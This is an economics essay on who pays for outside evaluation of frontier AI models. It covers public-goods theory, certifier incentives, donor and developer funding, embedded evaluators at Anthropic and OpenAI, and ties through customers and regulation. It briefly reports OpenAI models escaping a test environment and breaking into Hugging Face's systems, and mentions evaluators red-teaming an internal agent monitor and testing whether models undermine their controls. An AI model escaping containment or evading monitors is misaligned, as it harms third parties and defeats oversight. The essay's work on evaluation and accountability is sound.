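| Test | Cost ($m) | Gain to the developer ($m) | Gain to everyone else ($m) | Worth doing? | Would the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-leak certificate | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Water-plant warning | 1 | 0 | 50 | Yes | No |
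| Empty certificate | 1 | 2 | −2 | No | Yes |

The developer compares the cost of an evaluation with its own gain, whereas Samuelson's condition for a public good counts everyone's gain. The developer therefore buys both the useful certificate and the useless one, but not the test that would do the most good. Its gain from that test may even be negative, since a warning could put off customers or delay the release.

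If a thousand water plants tried to commission the test themselves, they would face the same free-rider problem as the shipowners, because the test costs $1 million and each plant would gain an average of only $50,000 from it.

### Selling information to many buyers

Demsetz (1970), in *The Private Production of Public Goods*, argued that private firms can supply goods that many people use at once if they can exclude people who don't pay. He compared such goods to a steer, which yields meat and a hide. Buyers of meat and buyers of hides pay different prices, and raising another steer is worthwhile if the two payments together cover its cost. A cinema audience shares the cost of a film in the same way.

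*The Optimal Supply of Public Goods* (Clemson Economics, 2000), a set of lecture notes on Demsetz's argument, explains that a seller may need to charge buyers different prices. Suppose a report costs $100,000 to produce. Two insurers would pay up to $40,000 each for it, and ten small firms up to $5,000 each, so it is worth $130,000 to them in total. A single price of $40,000 would bring in $80,000 from the insurers alone, and a single price of $5,000 would bring in only $60,000 from all twelve buyers. To cover its costs, the evaluator has to charge the insurers more than the small firms. Film studios do this by charging the most to people who want to see a film first. An evaluator could sell insurers early access and offer everyone else a cheaper version later.

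If nobody has to pay more than the report is worth to them, the price excludes nobody. Demsetz's scheme would then also answer Samuelson's objection to charging for something that costs nothing to share. A seller who charges a single price can still raise money. If the small firms would pay $10,000 each, charging everyone $10,000 would raise $120,000. The lecture notes therefore go too far in concluding that such a seller will produce nothing.

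Information is harder to sell than cinema tickets. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow 1962) noted that a buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. He can also copy it cheaply and undercut the original seller. Legal protection only partly helps, because using information tends to reveal it and staff take it with them when they change jobs.

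Buyers have the most trouble judging the value of a warning before they pay for it. An evaluator who tells a water company that a certain model can break into its control system has given away the most valuable part of the warning. If the evaluator says less, the company can't judge whether the rest is worth buying. Arrow thought that buyers might rely on the average value of similar information in the past, which would lead them to buy too little information and sometimes the wrong information.

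Evaluators can avoid some of this difficulty by selling a test before they run it, when neither side knows the result. The buyer then pays for the evaluator's skill and track record. This works much better for a developer commissioning a test of its own model than for a thousand water companies, which would first have to agree to act as one buyer.

### Publishing a good result

Developers may sometimes pay for results that everyone can read. Suppose four developers have models that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test. Customers see only published scores, and each developer earns $1 million for every point that customers expect its model to score. If nobody publishes, customers expect each model to score the average, 60, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. Customers then expect an average of 50 from the other three, so the developer with 70 publishes too, followed by the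 developer with 50. Customers can then work out that the last model would score 30.

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that it leads to full disclosure if sellers know their own quality and can prove it at no cost. On this view, the government does not need to force companies to publish.

A fee can stop the unravelling early. If the test costs $15 million, the developers with 90 and 70 still profit, because publishing raises their income by $30 million and $20 million. Customers expect an average of 40 from the last two developers, so the one with 50 would gain only $10 million by publishing and stays silent. Dranove and Jin list several other ways unravelling can fail, many of which are likely to apply to AI.

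Developers often do not know what their models can do until someone tests the models. A developer that publishes no results may be hiding a bad one or may never have run the test, and customers can't tell which. Requiring developers to publish what they find could make this worse, because they could avoid awkward results by testing less, just as a drug company that has to disclose every side effect it finds has a reason to look for fewer.

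Customers also have to notice when a seller leaves information out, and assume the worst. American makers of salad dressing could have printed the fat content on the bottle at little cost, but before a 1990 law took effect, many of those selling fattier dressings left it off. When they had to disclose it, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales. Shoppers had evidently not assumed that an unlabelled dressing was the fattiest kind.

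Competitors may also share an interest in keeping quiet about harms. Cigarette makers were reluctant to publish the long-term harms of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the news would have put people off cigarettes in general. Similarly, a developer might hesitate to advertise that its model gives attackers half as much help as rival models do.

Even complete unravelling would reveal only the qualities that customers will pay for. A bank choosing an AI system cares a lot about leaks of its own data. It would probably pay little extra for a model that is less useful to someone building a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Voluntary disclosure could therefore produce the data-leak certificate but leave the water-plant test undone.

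### What a lone certifier would reveal

Certifiers may also prefer to disclose very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, while still capturing much of the value of the trade.

This could happen with the four developers if they have no other way to prove their scores. Suppose one certifier tests all four models, keeps the scores to itself and offers every developer the same certificate. Customers expect 60 from a model with the certificate. They suspect that a model without it is the worst, and expect 30. Each developer will therefore pay up to $30 million for the certificate, and the certifier can collect nearly $120 million without giving customers any new information. If it published the exact scores for a flat fee, it could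 collect at most $60 million, because a fee low enough to attract the weaker developers would undercharge the stronger ones. The best developer is worse off than if the certifier did not exist, but it pays because it would be even worse off without a certificate.

Many real labels contain little detail. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary American Energy Star label, which shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which states how much energy the product uses. Underwriters Laboratories typically keeps its exact test results confidential. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, predict that pass-or-fail certificates will probably be the most common when sellers choose the test. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a profit-maximising certifier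 leaves some sellers uninformed about their own quality, so the market learns only part of the truth.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) shows that even his monopolist does not need to hide the scores if it can charge a different price for each grade. In the example, it could publish all four scores and charge nearly $60 million for the 90, $40 million for the 70 and $20 million for the 50, for the same total of almost $120 million. But a certifier that charges more for higher grades has a reason to award them too freely. These models avoid this problem by assuming that the certifier is honest.

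### How a developer differs from a ship

A captain who paid light dues wanted the light to be where his chart showed it, since a misplaced one could wreck his ship. A developer who commissions private findings likewise wants them to be accurate, because it wants to find faults before its customers do. But a developer who pays for a certificate or a published report may want a more favourable judgement than it deserves. The evaluator would then have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by the issuer whose bonds it rates.

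Customers and investors, though, want true verdicts. A hospital that trusts a false certificate may harm its patients, and an investor who trusts one may lose money. If customers and investors know an evaluator is lenient, they will ignore its certificates, and developers will have no reason to buy them. By this argument, an evaluator has to be strict to stay in business.

The argument is reasonable where customers can find out fairly soon whether a verdict was right. A bank would notice if a model certified as secure began leaking its data. The argument is much weaker for rare disasters. An evaluator who declared the water-plant model safe without testing it would be right nineteen times in twenty. Even common failures may not expose a careless certifier. Dranove and Jin cite a study which found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy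 as sites without one. The study's author blamed TRUSTe for issuing seals with little checking. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law journal article on certification, likewise finds that reputation often fails to keep certifiers honest.

Customers and investors don't always want the truth to be public either. An investor who already owns shares in a developer may prefer that nobody else finds out about a serious fault, though someone thinking of buying shares would like to know. A customer negotiating a price could gain from an evaluation that is too harsh.

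Making customers pay would also have a drawback. Stahl and Strausz found that certificates inform the market better when sellers buy them, because buyers can then draw conclusions from a missing one. When buyers decide whether to order a test, they learn nothing about the product from the lack of one. A certifier who sells to buyers also profits from their uncertainty, since they have no reason to pay for checking a product they already understand. In the model, the certifier sets its price so that weak sellers pose as strong ones often enough to keep buyers unsure. This is a reason to let developers pay, but it again depends on the assumption that the certifier tells the truth whoever pays.

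A lighthouse keeper, moreover, can light the lamp without a shipowner's help or approval. Some product testers are nearly as independent. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing organisation with state funding, used to order products from their makers, but now buys them in shops because it discovered that the makers were tampering with the samples. An AI evaluator can similarly subscribe to a model that is on sale, or download one that its developer has made freely available.

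An evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or the internal records that show how the company protects it from theft. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and products, which they consider insufficient. Developers who do allow deeper access usually set the terms in individual contracts that outsiders rarely see. An evaluator can therefore withhold its findings from people who don't pay, but it depends on the developer for the access it needs to produce them.

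An evaluator who publishes a harsh verdict may therefore lose access to the next model. Shlegeris agreed with a reader that this was concerning, but said that Redwood did not depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive without them. Losing access would do more harm to an organisation whose main business is testing unreleased models.

Evaluators could give low marks to developers who refuse access, just as customers in the unravelling argument assume the worst about silence. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, at first rated Google poorly for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, said that this made the ratings less credible. Shlegeris argues that if evaluators make their best guess about a secretive developer, it gains from secrecy when it is doing worse than they suppose,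 but if they assume the worst, it can tell its staff and others with inside knowledge that the evaluators have no idea what is going on. A low mark would be harder to ignore if it lost the developer sales, for instance if a hospital refused to buy the model until an evaluator had the access it needed.

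## Who pays for outside evaluation of frontier AI now?

When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. The cards also name many of the outsiders who took part in the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces each evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders.

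Developers carried out 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appear on different developers' cards, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and it is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Chance is a low bar, since a foundation worried about biological weapons will naturally support several groups that study them. But the concentration does mean that a few funders could weaken much of the field by withdrawing their support.

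The map probably misses some outside work and some payments. Developers write the cards, so an outsider's critical report may never appear in one. A simple count also gives an afternoon's automated test the same weight as months of red-teaming. The map can include only disclosed funding. Foundations commonly publish their grants, but a company's contract with an evaluator may be confidential, so developers may pay more often than the map shows.

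Brundage and colleagues count only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Many of the private evaluators focus on particular risks, and the few developers who take part in outside evaluation do so voluntarily.

### Donations

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees general-purpose AI.

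METR has not accepted money from AI companies, though it uses their models heavily without paying. It also refuses donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. In a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently posted some time earlier, METR described a looser rule that allowed gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half of its funding. That rule would have let people with a personal stake in a developer's success pay for a large share of that developer's evaluation.

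Donations can pay for what an evaluator cannot sell, such as public warnings and methods that anyone may copy. Donations funded medieval chapel lights in the same way. But donors can free ride on one another. Each foundation would like METR's work to continue but would rather another foundation paid for it.

AI developers' success also raises METR's costs, at a time when outside evaluation is becoming more important. According to its appeal, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for a frontier developer, and "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies limits how many it can recruit.

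### The developer pays

A developer can hire its evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would hire the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.

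Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity" for evaluation over five years. Reuters, in *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), described them as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording. Spread evenly, $1 billion comes to $200 million a year. The money is for building capacity, and Accenture plans to invest as much as Anthropic does, so the $200 million is not Accenture's annual fee. Accenture is partly like a lighthouse builder, who spent his own money in the hope of later income.

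*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the money for independent evaluation should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that it would pay Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic's announcement acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and no standard for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report.

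Accenture has other reasons to want Claude to do well. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two firms would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc reports that no organisation uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass its consultants and their clients.

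The consulting business also gives Accenture a reason to look for faults. If Claude leaked a client's data, the client might well blame the consultants who had installed it. But that reason applies mainly to faults that hurt clients, not to ones that would help a stranger attack a water plant.

A large firm is also harder to intimidate than a small one. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's money, while an evaluator with ten employees and one client might have to close. But Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in after-hours trading when the companies announced the deal. Investors evidently thought the deal was valuable, and Accenture's managers will not want to lose it.

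In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it looks for evaluators who have expertise, own no shares in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture works with other AI suppliers and could stay in business without Anthropic. It is less clear that Accenture is operationally independent of Anthropic, because it has 30,000 people trained on Claude.

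### Taxes, customers and commissions

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023. It can test for dangers to the whole public without finding a customer for the results, so it is the closest thing in AI to a lighthouse funded by general taxation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute also supports METR, so public money pays for some private evaluation.

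Tax funding removes the need to please developers but makes the work depend on ministers. In 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute and said it would concentrate on security and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Public money also doesn't guarantee access, because developers who consent to an institute testing their unreleased models can withdraw that consent.

Businesses that use AI pay for other tests. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that many companies, including the American defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes rankings of models by ability, price and speed, and sells more detailed analysis and private testing. Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law and finance, and keeps many of its questions secret so developers cannot train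 on them.

A published ranking attracts readers, some of whom buy advice about which model suits their business. They mostly want to know how well a model works and what it costs. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and neglect things like how often a model writes insecure code. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it has a reason to find fault with existing ones, but the complaint fits what one would expect customers to pay for. A firm that publishes rankings may also sell private tests to developers, and it then has to rank its own clients' models.

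Developers sometimes pay outside organisations to design tests rather than to judge a particular model. In 2024, Anthropic offered money and help from its experts to organisations that could design reliable tests of advanced abilities (BigDATAwire, 2024). This looks safer than paying for a judgement of one model, because a good test applies to every developer's models. But the sponsor can influence which abilities the test measures, and may see the questions.

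FrontierMath shows how evaluation funded by an AI developer can go wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, released this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them and their solutions, but its contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model the following month. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, later admitted that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said that OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back some solutions as a check.

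Epoch took OpenAI's money but still published a result that was awkward for the company. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25 per cent for o3. When the model went on sale in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10 per cent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power. The commission had done harm earlier, when OpenAI announced its score, because readers had no way of knowing that the company had paid for the test and seen the answers.

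### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested a developer's models by sending prompts over the internet, so they could not see how the developer used them internally or whether staff followed the rules. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access similar to an employee's.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August staff from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to find out how some of its models had behaved when they escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stayed six days instead of the planned two, but they could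 not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to give evaluators access on a larger scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a lasting arrangement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that evaluators there would also have "employee-like access."

Anthropic moved first, giving six METR employees the use of its equipment, offices and internal tools in October. METR does not take developers' money, so its donors are in effect paying these employees' salaries while they work at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions about Claude's safety and that Anthropic has no veto. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that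 Anthropic can require METR to black out certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct a model during training.

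Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and workspace. It must also approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether they can see anything beyond what the agreement lists.

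Goodfire's role, by contrast, looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He based this on the description of the job, not on any disclosed fee. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some of them. A developer has good reason to buy mostly private findings like these, and they are likely to make the model safer, but they do less to help an outsider decide whether to believe OpenAI.

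Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months at OpenAI, examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the gaps affect its conclusions.

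Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from its conversations with OpenAI's employees. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also makes facts that only employees know the hardest to publish, although talking to employees is most useful for learning those facts.

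Transluce faces a tighter restriction, because its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about it. They must also show OpenAI the report before publishing it, and OpenAI can ask for cuts. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The committee is independent of the company's managers, but it belongs to the organisation whose tests Transluce is reviewing.

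Charnock and colleagues recommended that developers have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while evaluators keep control of the text and say whether the cuts matter. Apollo's terms come fairly close to this. The ban on results about internal models does not, because it covers all results, favorable or not, even when they contain nothing sensitive. It is also an odd limit on evaluators embedded at OpenAI, since access to internal models is their main advantage over outsiders, who can already test the public ones.

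Critics said that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

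OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. This is a reasonable defence of a first trial, and Transluce has already agreed with OpenAI to attempt a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI deserved some credit for choosing credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to. But a developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them.

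### Access as payment in kind

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still rely heavily on them. METR lists "significant free tokens" in its account of its finances. Developers measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are short pieces of text. METR uses the free tokens for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and says in its fundraising appeal that several developers leave the access open even when it is not evaluating anything for them. It gives this as an example of why it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

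METR does not put a price on this access, but an invented example shows how it could matter. Suppose an evaluator raises $8 million a year from donors and spends it all on staff and offices. It also gets free access to models that would cost $4 million at list prices, with half of that value coming from one developer. If that developer ended the free access, the evaluator would have to find another $2 million, a quarter of what its donors give, or do less research. Providing the access may cost the developer much less than $2 million, since list prices include a profit and the developer may have idle computers.

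With enough money, the evaluator could buy back what it had lost if the model was on sale, but it could not buy permission to test an unreleased model or talk to the engineers who trained it. A private lighthouse builder also needed permission, but he got it from the Crown rather than from the shipowners who would pay the toll.

A developer can also narrow access without ending it. For example, OpenAI approves in advance which employees can talk freely to Apollo, and could approve fewer next time.

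This dependence can influence an evaluator even if no developer makes a threat. An evaluator that hopes to work with a company next year may soften a criticism or choose a less awkward subject. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because they would have to compare the published report with the one the evaluator would otherwise have written.

METR's record gives some reason to think it has resisted. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had shared unpublished material for the review, and METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Eight months after that risk report, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than before. In November METR published another assessment, on how much AI was speeding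 up Anthropic's research, which according to NPR worried many people in the field.

So METR has kept its place at Anthropic despite its harsh judgements. But this is only one evaluator and one developer, at a time when Anthropic was publicly urging its rivals to accept more scrutiny. Telling a company its argument is weak is also easier on both sides than telling it to cancel a profitable release. A better test will come when an embedded evaluator reports something that costs its host a lot of money.

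Two things make it harder for a developer to threaten an evaluator with loss of access. An evaluator that works with several developers can survive a quarrel with one, and METR has carried out trial assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator can also insist on the right to say publicly what it was not allowed to see. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of its agreement, and Transluce will list which of its requests OpenAI approved and declined. This makes refusals public but does not oblige OpenAI to approve any request.

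### Where the donors' money comes from

Some critics doubt that donations make an evaluator independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that had just published an open letter on the conditions for embedding evaluators. He argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that people move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is the head of Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which directs donors' money. He asked how readers would feel if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors of BP and Shell.

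Many of these charities have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

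Bak-Coleman quotes METR's written test for conflicts of interest. Staff are to list every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and how each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

The test works fairly well for staff. A researcher who left Anthropic last month could work on a different company's model, or METR could disclose the connection and let readers judge. Readers can also weigh a marriage once it is public. In the Hugging Face case, the timing matters. A board seat that nobody had yet offered could not have influenced the investigator, though readers might reasonably want to know when the discussions began.

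The quoted test is less useful against Bak-Coleman's main complaint, because it covers the people working on one assessment and not the evaluator's donors. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees does not solve this problem either. It stops an OpenAI engineer from giving, but as METR states it, the ban would not by itself exclude an early investor who owns a hundred times as many shares and has never worked there. Some of METR's money also comes through funds that pool gifts from many donors, which makes the original source harder to trace.

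It matters whether the donor stands to gain from a lenient verdict. A foundation that gives an evaluator $5 million and holds $1 billion of shares in a developer would lose $10 million, twice its grant, if a damning report lowered the share price by 1 per cent. It would lose nothing if it had already sold the shares. Bak-Coleman expects this answer and replies that the public sees the overall pattern, not the details of each donor's investments. That is a fair point about public trust, but it does not show that any evaluator has softened a report.

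According to Curi, the main reply from AI companies and safety officials is that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know where to look for trouble. This justifies hiring developers' former employees, but it has no bearing on who should pay them. METR could employ the same people with money from a source unconnected to AI.

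The complaints about evaluators also imply different biases. One would expect an evaluator friendly with the developers to play down dangers, whereas critics of effective altruism tend to accuse it of exaggerating them. Bak-Coleman himself calls the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity a crank claim. Donors who fear a catastrophe have little reason to pay for reassurance, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is consistent with having such donors. These donors might welcome alarming results too readily, which needs different safeguards from leniency.

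Donors most clearly influence what evaluators study. If most of the money comes from people worried about losing control of AI or about biological weapons, evaluators will become skilled at testing for those risks. They may then neglect more common harms, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, that nobody has offered a grant to study. Even if METR lets no donor influence its reports, it could still be unable to investigate a danger that none of them will pay it to study.

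## What could AI evaluation be tied to so that someone has to pay?

English lighthouse owners could charge passing ships because the ships eventually had to stop at a port. Collecting the fee there was a tie, which makes paying for a service that is hard to charge for a condition of getting something else the payer wants. AI developers also need things that others can withhold, such as customers' business, computing power, government contracts and permission to sell.

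### How much a tie can collect

A hospital chain might refuse to buy any AI model without an outside evaluation. If its contract would bring a developer $3 million in profit, and the developer could sell the same computing time to a law firm for a profit of $2 million, losing the hospitals would cost the developer only $1 million. It would therefore pay at most $1 million for the evaluation. That would cover a $500,000 test for data leaks but not a $4 million study of whether the model helps beginners make a biological weapon.

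A fee tied to a good can be at most *V* − *A*, where *V* is the developer's profit with the good and *A* is its profit from the best alternative without it. English light dues were well below this limit, because a captain who avoided every English port to save a few pounds would have lost all his trade there.

Several customers together can give a developer reason to pay for an evaluation that one customer alone would not justify. With five customers like the hospital chain, the developer could lose $5 million, more than the $4 million study costs, but it has reason to pay only if all five ask for that study and accept the same report. If each wants a different test, the developer compares the cost of each test with the $1 million it would lose on that customer.

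Even when a lot of money depends on an evaluation, developers may spend very little on it. If $50 million of profit depends on "an independent safety evaluation", a developer can choose between a two-day check for $100,000 and a three-month investigation for $5 million. One that cares only about the sales will buy the two-day check. It would pay up to $50 million to meet the condition, but it only has to buy the cheapest evaluation that the wording allows. A shipowner could not pick a cheaper lighthouse, and the patent fixed the toll he paid.

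### Customers who ask for a report

Sales of business software are already tied to evaluation in this way. Before a bank lets a software company hold its data, the bank's security staff often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accounting firm examines how the company protects its customers' data. American law does not generally require the report, but software companies pay for it because they lose sales without it.

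The supplier hires the accounting firm and writes a description of its own systems and controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might pick a sample of employees who left during that time and check that the supplier closed their accounts promptly.

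Suppliers usually show the report only to customers and likely customers who agree to keep it confidential. One report can satisfy hundreds of them, so their separate demands add up. Some customers study the list of failed controls, while others just check that a report exists. A supplier whose customers all just check has little reason to pay for a demanding auditor.

In March 2026 an anonymous Substack post accused the compliance start-up Delve of inventing evidence for its clients and writing conclusions that auditors then rubber-stamped. Delve called the post misleading and said that independent auditors issued the final reports. The alleged conduct is what one would expect when the supplier chooses the auditor and the customer cares only that a report exists, though the accusation does not show how common the practice is.

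OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports, so customers can evidently make frontier developers pay for an inspection. But these reports cover how developers protect customers' data. A customer such as a bank has much less reason to insist on the water-plant test, which mainly protects strangers. An AI version of SOC 2 would therefore mainly fund checks for leaks, unreliable answers and agents that exceed their permissions.

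### Clouds and app stores

A platform that many companies depend on can impose the same condition on all of them. In 2018 Google announced that many outside apps with access to people's Gmail messages would need a security assessment from a firm it had approved. Developers would pay for the assessment, which Google expected to cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more. Some small developers complained that their apps did not earn that much. Tying the assessment to Gmail access could not raise enough money from them to cover it. Google later introduced cheaper kinds of assessment.

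Cloud companies could similarly refuse to rent computers to a developer, or to offer its model to their customers, until an outsider has evaluated the model. This is the only private tie that could cover a model that its developer never sells, because the developer still needs computers to train the model and use it internally.

But cloud companies have much less power over frontier developers than Google had over a small app maker. Frontier developers spend so much on computing that cloud companies compete for their business, and a developer that faced a strict condition at one could move to another. Google and Meta also have their own data centres. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so all three would lose money if a harsh evaluation delayed a release. Google also makes models that compete with the ones it would inspect. Cloud companies are more likely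 to focus on faults that could damage their own systems or reputations than on dangers elsewhere.

### Government purchasing

A government is a large customer and has more reason than a bank to care about harm to third parties. It pays for much of the emergency response to an attack on a water plant, and voters may blame it for the damage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

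The American government already does something similar for cloud services through FedRAMP, a security programme that has long relied on accredited outside assessors hired by the cloud companies. The companies pay first and can recover some of the cost in their prices, so taxpayers indirectly pay for part of the inspection.

Purchasing rules can require a dangerous-capability test that no private customer would demand. If a government contract brings a developer $40 million in profit that it could not earn elsewhere, that profit could pay for the $4 million biological-weapons study ten times over. But an agency that wants a tool for summarising letters has little reason to ask for such a study, since it would narrow the choice of suppliers and raise the price. The requirement would probably have to come from someone with authority over many agencies.

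A developer can avoid the purchasing rule by not selling to the government. It could also sell the government a special version and have the evaluator test only that version, not the public one. To prevent this, the rule would need to cover the underlying model and the company's internal use of it.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

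The Code specifies what the developer has to buy in more detail than most ties do. Companies that sign it agree to test their models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with biological and chemical weapons. The Code would cover the water-plant test, even though none of the developer's customers would have paid for it.

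There are two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators for a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the required assessment. It can also go ahead without them if it looks early enough and finds no one qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

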